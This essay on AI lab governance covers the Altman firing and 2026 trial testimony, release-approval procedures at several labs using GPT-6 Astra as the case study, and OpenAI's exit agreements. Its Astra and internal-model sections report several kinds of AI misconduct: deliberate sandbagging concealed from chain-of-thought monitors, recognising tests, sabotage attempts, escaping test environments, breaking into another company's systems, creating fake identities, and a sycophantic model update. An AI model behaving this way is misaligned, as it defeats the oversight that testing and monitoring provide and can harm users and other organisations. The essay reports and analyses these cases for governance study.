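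Toner testified by video that the directors fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. The pattern concerned his honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever's approach to Toner was a starting point for the decision.

In video testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. She had joined in 2018 with cautious optimism about the nonprofit structure, which relied on Altman and other managers to keep the board informed. By 2023 the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, a clear case of the agency problem.

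Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others. One of her complaints was about whether a model needed a safety review before release. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

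Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Under cross-examination, he would not accept that the old board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, read Altman a list of four people who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Their accounts were not fully independent, because Murati supplied most of Sutskever's material and Sutskever's concerns helped persuade the directors. Toner and McCauley also had reason to resent Altman, because they lost their board seats when he returned, and Murati and Sutskever had reason to compete with him, because they now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the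 company was probably paying his lawyers, so his testimony was hardly in his own interest.

On balance, the testimony makes it hard to believe that the directors invented their complaint, because they had heard it from two of the most senior people in the company. The witnesses could not settle whether Altman meant to deceive anyone, since that depends on his state of mind.

### The New Yorker investigation

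In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, the New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had spoken to more than a hundred people, and to Altman more than a dozen times. They had also obtained Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei kept while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

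In the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow had looked for a single piece of conclusive evidence of wrongdoing and found none. Farrow said that most of their sources felt unable to rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Farrow leaned towards a milder explanation, that Altman is a people-pleaser who tells each person what they want to hear. The reporters also examined widespread allegations that Altman pursued minors, found no evidence for them, and concluded that rivals were spreading them.

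The rest of their work is more credible because they were willing to clear Altman of the worst charge. But their sources were not under oath, and some were competitors. Amodei, for example, runs OpenAI's main rival, and his notes blame OpenAI's problems on "Sam himself".

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the outside review, which they oversaw. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day.

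WilmerHale concluded that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted in haste, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. The lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding leaves open whether his conduct was enough to justify firing him, though some press coverage took it to mean that the directors should not have done so.

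The lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This fits the testimony, because a director who believes that the chief executive has misled colleagues about a safety review has a reason to distrust him even if she thinks the product is safe. The finding rules out the popular theory that the board had discovered a dangerous model, but safety may still have played a part in the dispute.

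OpenAI never published a full report, and there may not be one. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said the lawyers had submitted a report that OpenAI kept private. Two years later, according to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker reported that the review had produced no written report. If so, the new directors relied on oral briefings, and nobody can check the published summary against the lawyers' conclusions.

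Taylor and Summers have defended the review by pointing to the number of interviews and documents, and to ample input from Toner and McCauley. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, which he didn't need to say if he only wanted to discredit it. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. These are fair answers to the charge that the review was a sham, but they don't address the complaint about the missing report. A company can have legitimate reasons to avoid a written report, since opponents in a lawsuit may demand it and witnesses may want confidentiality, but it still needs to give outsiders something they can examine if it wants them to trust its overseers.

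### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

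The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, whether Altman had been honest with his board, or whether the directors had been right to fire him. The verdict therefore does not establish whether the testimony against him was true.

### Shares, jobs and computing power

One explanation for the board's defeat is that employees and investors had too much to lose. Many employees held shares, and investors were preparing to buy some of those shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had no vote, but it supplied the company's computing power and could offer the staff jobs.

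That offer made signing the letter the safer choice for employees, whatever they thought of Altman's honesty. An employee with $1 million in shares might suspect that the directors are right about him. If she signs and he returns, she keeps her shares and her job. If she signs and he doesn't, she can go to Microsoft. If she refuses and most of her colleagues leave, she is left with shares in a company that has lost most of its staff. Signing also becomes safer with each colleague who signs. The 700 signatures therefore show how much pressure the board was under, but they are weak evidence of whether the staff believed Altman.

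The offer also weakened the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI collapse. Toner may have been right that the mission could justify this, but the same people would then have continued the same research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. This gave even a director who cared nothing for the company's value a good reason to back down.

Money was probably not the only reason people signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his shares and had signed to try to save the company, and Murati also said she feared its collapse. Some employees admired Altman. Nobody can now tell how much each motive mattered, because all of them were reasons to sign.

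If this pressure decided the outcome, protecting a board requires limiting what investors can do without a vote, as well as taking their votes away. A lab could buy computing power from several suppliers, or ask a large investor to promise not to recruit the lab's staff in bulk for six months after a change of chief executive. That promise would be hard to get from an investor whose money the lab needs, and agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers can break competition law.

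### A dismissal without reasons

The directors also made little attempt to persuade anybody, so employees heard mostly Altman's side. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but declined to give details, even to Murati, whom they had just put in charge. The staff letter complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence. McCauley testified that directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile telephoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup".

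The board had reasons to stay silent. A dismissed executive can sue over what his former employer says about him. Publishing the screenshots would also have exposed Murati as the board's main source while she was trying to hold the company together. And the case was hard to summarize because it consisted of many small incidents; Farrow and Marantz's version runs to about 16,000 words.

It is uncertain whether a fuller statement would have worked. By May 2026 much of the evidence was public, some of it sworn, and Altman was still chief executive. But by then the board supported him and the company was valued at $852 billion. In November 2023 the staff were undecided for at least a few hours, and a credible account might have persuaded some of them.

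A board that expects to explain itself needs to decide before the vote what it will publish and who will see the rest in confidence. It also needs lawyers and press advisers who don't work for the chief executive. An outside investigator's written findings would help more than the directors' own account, because employees would not have to rely on directors they hardly knew.

### Preparation

Several accounts suggest that the board prepared badly. Sutskever, who voted for the firing, later called the process "rushed" and blamed this on the directors' inexperience. WilmerHale also criticised the haste. Farrow took the directors' concerns seriously but said that they had not performed well strategically.

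Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors chose an interim chief executive who turned out to want Altman back, and they explored a merger only after the firing, when they had little bargaining power left. They said their decision resulted from a "deliberative review process", but Sutskever recalled no discussion with them about interviewing the people named in his memo.

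The directors did have reasons to act quickly, and may have believed that a slower process would be stopped before it finished. Sutskever thought that Altman would end the discussions if he heard of them, and every additional interview would have increased the risk that he would hear. The majority was also fragile. Toner had published an article in October that criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, a four-to-two vote would have become a three-to-three tie.

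This explanation seems the most useful for anyone designing a board. Better preparation might not have been enough, because careful directors would still have faced Microsoft's offer. But they might have found out beforehand that Murati would not support them and chosen a successor who would.

Directors can avoid choosing between secrecy and a proper inquiry if they set up a process for investigations before they need one. A standing committee of independent directors, with its own lawyer and the right to interview staff, can look into a complaint without first asking the chief executive. Rules can allow the board to suspend him on full pay while an outside firm investigates and he prepares his answer. Suspending Altman would not have removed the pressure from investors or prevented him from telephoning employees. But the directors would have been asking staff to wait a few weeks for findings,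 which is much easier to accept than a final decision without reasons.

The new board adopted some reforms in March 2024, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff. These may alert directors to problems sooner, but they do less to help a board that has already decided to dismiss Altman. When he testified, Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company. Molo asked him whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, and Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

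## Tracing how a model is approved for release

A large lab releases new models every few months, and someone has to approve each one. The labs' published procedures follow roughly the same order. Staff test what the model can do, compare the results with the thresholds in the lab's safety framework, and add safeguards. An internal group reviews the evidence, an executive decides whether to release the model, and the lab notifies the board. The lab then publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests.

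OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case for tracing these steps because the company published its rules and much of its evidence.

### From capability tests to a system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to some powerful agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), even if only staff will use them. A change to an existing model requires a new review if the old test report no longer applies, for example when customers become able to retrain the model. In doubtful cases, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

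Staff first run automated tests for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. They may add slower tests by human experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

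The Safety Advisory Group compares such evidence with two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase an existing danger, while a Critical one could create a new kind of danger. A model counts as Critical for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The group also weighs how reliable the tests were, so a score alone doesn't determine the classification. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first time it had reached that conclusion about one of its models.

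A model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. Staff have to consider both malicious users and damage the model might do unprompted. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because the other 8.5% got past the model, OpenAI also uses classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. If the classifiers caught nine in ten of those (an invented figure), 0.85% of the original requests would succeed. The true rate could be much higher, since an attacker can try thousands of times and a trick that works on the model may also work on the classifiers. The danger left after all the safeguards is called residual risk.

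After reading the reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. It also considers what other companies' models already make possible. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

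OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. The company's leadership can decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". There is a case for this rule, because a group that never finished its review could otherwise block a release without taking responsibility for blocking it. But leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so they advise an executive who decides whether to reappoint them.

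OpenAI's leaders brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on major releases, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require directors to vote before a launch, so a release goes ahead unless they intervene.

For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact sensitive details. It published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) mentions what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, but outsiders cannot tell from these two statements whether the chief executive followed it.

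### Who makes the final decision at each lab

Altman's authority over releases did not change when OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older document for details of how the company approves a deployment.

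Anthropic's rule used to be about as clear. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, decided together whether to release a model, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Jared Kaplan became responsible scaling officer in 2024. As a co-founder with his own vote in the founders' group, he depends less on Amodei than an ordinary employee would, but he shares Amodei's interest in the company's success.

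In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, which may not have kept this rule. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, which runs to May 2026, does not identify who now makes the final decision, but it does show that the trust has gained a larger role. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its released models. They also approve the choice of reviewers. These powers give the trustees a source of information besides management, but do not let them stop a release.

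The other three labs' 2025 frameworks are vaguer, and later revisions may differ.

| Lab | Final decision | Role of others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or his designee | Safety Advisory Group recommends; board can reverse |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer until February 2026; unclear since | Board and trust receive information; trust can request outside review |
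| Google DeepMind (2025) | An appropriate governance body, which the framework does not single out | Internal safety councils review the evidence |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | Research and product teams assess the remaining risk |
| SpaceX's AI division (xAI's 2025 framework) | Not clearly assigned | A "risk owner" handles each type of danger |

This vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria and found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every item would have scored 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

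A company has some reason not to name the office that approves releases in a public document. Google, for example, would have had to rewrite a more specific rule when it reorganised the leadership of its AI lab in August 2026. But if a framework refers only to "leadership", it is hard to establish who accepted the risk when a release goes wrong. The omission matters less than it appears to at Meta and SpaceX, because Zuckerberg and Musk can overrule whoever signs. Governments can also undo a release. In June 2026, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

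### Launches that directors heard about afterwards

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board learned of the launch through social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She said she was used to the board not being informed about things.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, had answered this complaint in The Economist in 2024. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI released a dangerous new model without its directors' knowledge, but a less convincing excuse for not telling the board about ChatGPT. A chat window can bring a model to many more people, and a director might have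 wanted to ask how they would use it. Under today's framework, staff would at least have to consider whether the new form of access made the earlier tests inapplicable.

In the second case, in late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. This internal group, which included members from Microsoft, was meant to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, and Tasha McCauley, a former director, described the episode at the 2026 trial.

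According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), the independent directors found out about the India test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. When a former OpenAI researcher told The New York Times about the test in 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from a model that became GPT-4, and that the Deployment Safety Board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

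Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, and nobody has shown that the test caused serious harm. The case is good evidence that a partner with a copy of the model could bypass the review, but not that OpenAI or Microsoft put people in India in danger. The missing review still matters because the purpose of a review is to find out whether a model is dangerous. If staff may skip it whenever they expect a harmless result, they will also skip it for a dangerous model that they wrongly expect to be harmless.

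A lab can also carry out its tests and release something harmful anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the formal tests and a trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later admitted it had made the wrong decision. More paperwork would probably not have prevented this, since the testers' warning had already reached the people who approved the update.

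### Disputed legal advice and a week of testing

Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, from the Deployment Safety Board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

Miscommunication, which Altman also blamed for his dismissal, could explain this, because a lawyer's remark that a review might be unnecessary can easily become a firm exemption when someone repeats it. But Hagey describes a similar incident in the winter of 2022, when Altman told directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found approval for only one.

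Both incidents came to light because someone checked with the original source. A lab can make such checks routine by having lawyers and reviewers send their written conclusions directly to the board, not through the executive who wants to launch. OpenAI's present framework is better in one respect, because the Safety Advisory Group now decides whether a model needs a review. But OpenAI's leaders can still make decisions without the group, so a determined chief executive might still avoid a review.

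The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date for the model's original release in May. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release, and one said that they had basically failed at the process.

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team called the schedule intense but defended the results, and said that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the framework then in force allowed release. This suggests that the compressed tests did not miss a catastrophic danger, but it does not make the schedule acceptable. A team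 that finds something alarming on the fifth day of a seven-day test has almost no time to investigate, and colleagues may already have announced the launch.

### Reports that came late

A lab that publishes nothing at launch may still have tested its model thoroughly. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) until 16 April. Critics also complained that the first version of the card was thin and did not discuss Google DeepMind's safety framework. Google answered that it had tested the model, that experimental releases help it gather feedback, and that it would publish a report once the model was generally available.

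This distinction makes sense if only a few testers can use the experimental version. But Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to people with free accounts within days, so the public was using the model before outside researchers had a safety report to read. If a lab can postpone its report by calling a widely available model experimental, it can easily avoid its own rule.

The gap was longer for Grok 4. xAI, now part of SpaceX, released the model on 9 July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later, on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said soon after the launch that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The company's executives may therefore have had the results when they approved the release. But nobody outside the company could check whether the tests were adequate while the model was attracting its first users, when it would have been most useful to know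 about a serious omission.

### GPT-6 Astra and the problem of monitoring

OpenAI delayed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also paused its largest planned training run, and staff began stopping any process that set off a security alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures were a substantial burden, which is evidence that the company's safety rules influenced what it did.

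Astra would have faced a different test under OpenAI's original framework. The company used to say that it would release no model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Since April 2025, it has instead asked whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so it can release even a Critical model. OpenAI argued that the lower risk levels had played no practical part in its work and that good safeguards can reduce a danger without making the model less capable.

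OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it missed this step. It was still preparing the update in August 2026, after it had begun to suspect that Astra was Critical, and it mentioned no new version in either of its September statements on the release. OpenAI did not break a firm commitment, since it had stated only an expectation, but its rules for Critical models were still incomplete when it first needed them.

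The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The most serious criticism concerns the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Staff and automated monitors read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. OpenAI itself reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In one test, the company told each model to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra.

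This result matters for the approval process because approval begins with capability tests. If a model could deliberately fail those tests without anyone noticing, the lab might place it below a threshold it had crossed and require too few safeguards. OpenAI wrote that if a model covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra evidently did not hide its skill at cyberattacks, since OpenAI rated it Critical. That is reassuring about this release, but it does not show that the tests would catch a model that underperformed on purpose.

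In its defence, OpenAI says that Astra can evade monitors when told to but is less inclined than Sol to misbehave. In one set of tests, the company planted decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol tried to reach the decoys 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Monitors with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts in some tests. OpenAI therefore added monitoring to all outside uses in which Astra operates tools, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

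These are real improvements, but six days after the release OpenAI revised the system card to say more about their limits. The company now warns that not observing failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in every setting, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which also examined Astra, had too little time for a deep analysis and could not complete its tests of how easily people can monitor the model when it works as an agent. The institute did find that Astra could follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol.

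*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI released Astra two days after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". The timing is awkward for the company. The evidence supports both OpenAI's view that Astra behaved better than Sol in most tests and the critics' view that OpenAI would find it harder to notice if Astra behaved badly. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to release such a model. Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or his designee decides, and the public's protection depends on the board being willing to reverse that decision.

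### Models that never reach the public

An approval process built around release may come too late, because a lab's staff use a model before customers do. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use. Such a model could have access to the lab's code and computers without facing the scrutiny that comes with a launch.

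Incidents during internal testing have worried some of the labs' researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models also escaped from closed test environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved Sol. A source told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers.

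In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic researcher as saying that more senior employees were more concerned. He said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, which means making them pursue the goals people intend. He also said that companies kept building these systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Two such accounts do not show how many employees agree, and worried employees may be more willing than their colleagues to speak out.

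After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it secured its systems. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, less than a week before it released Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios.

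OpenAI has started to move some checks earlier. For Astra, it required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it, and then restricted access for an initial period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make the argument for AI as rigorous as in those industries, because new abilities can appear unpredictably as models improve.

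## Reading a lab's confidentiality and non-disparagement terms

The public learned about the hurried testing of GPT-4o and Microsoft's unreviewed trial in India largely because former OpenAI employees talked to reporters. Whether staff feel free to do that depends partly on the contracts they sign when they join or leave a lab. Someone reading such a contract needs to check what it forbids people to say, how long the ban lasts, whether they may mention the ban, what they lose by refusing to sign or breaking the terms, and what the contract exempts.

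Confidentiality terms protect information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. Such a clause usually restricts more speech than defamation law, which punishes false statements that damage a reputation, because a true statement can also be disparaging. Fortune (2024) notes that people can already use defamation law against someone who lies about them, so a company mainly needs the clause for criticism that is true or a matter of opinion.

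The duration of a non-disparagement clause matters because companies change. A former employee who promised in 2019 never to criticise a lab can't criticise a model it releases in 2026, even if she knows only what she has read in the newspapers. If the contract also forbids her to mention the clause, outsiders can't tell whether she is silent because she has no complaints or because she signed it.

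The penalty for refusing to sign may differ from the penalty for signing and then speaking. Someone who turns down three extra months' pay in return for silence is no worse off, but someone who refuses under threat of losing shares she has already earned could lose them. The company should state plainly in any exemptions that staff may talk to regulators, the police and their own lawyers. A phrase such as "to the extent permitted by law" is much less helpful to someone who doesn't know the law.

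### OpenAI's exit documents

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Five days later she published a second article with some of the documents.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from shortly afterwards, quotes the main clauses. Signers agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about the company to any third party if reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. They also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Piper wrote, in a passage the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. Anyone who broke it was liable without limit for any damages OpenAI might suffer.

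Another clause forbade signers to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. The LessWrong post first described this as a ban on almost anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include advising a government to regulate it. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of the agreements, thought the clause only prohibited stealing business relationships. His reading seems more natural, but an employee without a lawyer could not be sure a court would agree.

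Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned. A termination letter required departing employees to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue the company, within 60 days to keep their units. The founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

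The holding company's documents also let OpenAI choose who could take part in share sales. OpenAI was private, so its staff couldn't sell their shares on a stock market and generally had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy them. When one former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers. He would still have owned his units, but might have had no way to sell them.

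One signer, who later worked at the AI evaluator METR, wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had also not allowed the signer to donate the equity or give it to another employee. Former staff can hold equity they are unable to sell for years. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, who called the vested equity he could not yet sell a "huge proportion of my net worth". Ho was worried about what would happen to its value, not about a ban on criticism, but a person with that much money tied up in a company has reason to stay on good terms with it.

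In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI also gave people only seven days to sign before the documents expired. One employee who asked for another week to review them met resistance. A company representative told another employee that not signing could affect their equity, and that this was true for everyone. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

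### Daniel Kokotajlo and the cost of an unused threat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. According to TIME, he refused to sign the exit agreement, risking about $2 million in equity. He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He did not yet know what he might want to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain free to criticise it.

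Despite his refusal, he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. He could say that he distrusted the company's leaders, but he could not publish its secrets to show why.

Most people in his position seem to have signed. Suppose that one of them later wants to write a critical article and thinks there is only a 5% chance that OpenAI would punish her by taking $2 million in equity. The expected cost of publishing is then:

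0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000

She thinks the threat is 95% likely to be empty, but her expected loss from the article is still as much as many people earn in a year.

This sum understates the cost for somebody with most of her wealth in the company. Economists often use a logarithmic formula, which treats losing half of one's wealth as equally painful for rich and poor people. If the $2 million is 85% of what she owns, her total wealth is about $2.35 million. A 5% chance of keeping only 15% of it is as bad as a certain loss of about 9%, because 0.15 to the power of 0.05 is roughly 0.91. She would pay up to about $213,000 to avoid the risk, more than twice the expected cost.

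She would gain very little money from the article, while any benefit from the warning would go mostly to the public. This is the externality problem again, except that here a private cost discourages something useful. A company can take advantage of this at little expense by making a threat it may never have to carry out.

Not everyone reasons this way. The signer who went to METR could not recall the risk of financial penalties ever affecting a decision, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The signer thought the agreement probably still had some effect, because they wanted to be known as someone who keeps promises. Hilton suggested that some people may not have noticed the clause when they signed.

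### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have". Jason Kwon, then the company's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

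The documents cast doubt on these accounts. In April 2023, Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents, which included the power to cancel equity. Kwon and Diane Yoon, who ran the personnel department, had signed a termination letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret non-disparagement agreement.

The signatures show that Altman had the opportunity to know, and Gizmodo took them as a sign that he did. But chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and he may have done so here. It is much harder to believe that nobody in OpenAI's senior management knew, given the other signatures and an email describing the threat as normal practice. When Vox asked whether Altman's statement contradicted the documents he had signed, OpenAI did not answer.

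His other claim, that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, may well be true, but a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it. It also doesn't cover the threat to exclude people from share sales. OpenAI responded to that point by saying that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

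Within a week of the first article, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and said it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. In August 2024, Altman wrote that the company had voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity.

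The emails to former staff were less uniform. In some, OpenAI said that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than a release because a company can change its intentions. In others, it released people from the ban on criticism but did not mention their promise to keep the agreement secret. One recipient wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him, but realised he might still be forbidden to admit that the ban had existed, so he wrote to the company for permission. It agreed, but a less persistent person might have stayed silent.

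The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the terms, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. Piper replied to the post that she was quite confident OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely. About half a dozen former employees she had known before the announcement all told her that the company had released them. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a release email. People who had signed earlier did not always receive one, but could get a release by asking. Her evidence is better than the count of public statements, because most people have little reason to announce that they are now free to criticize a former employer.

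### Anthropic's severance terms

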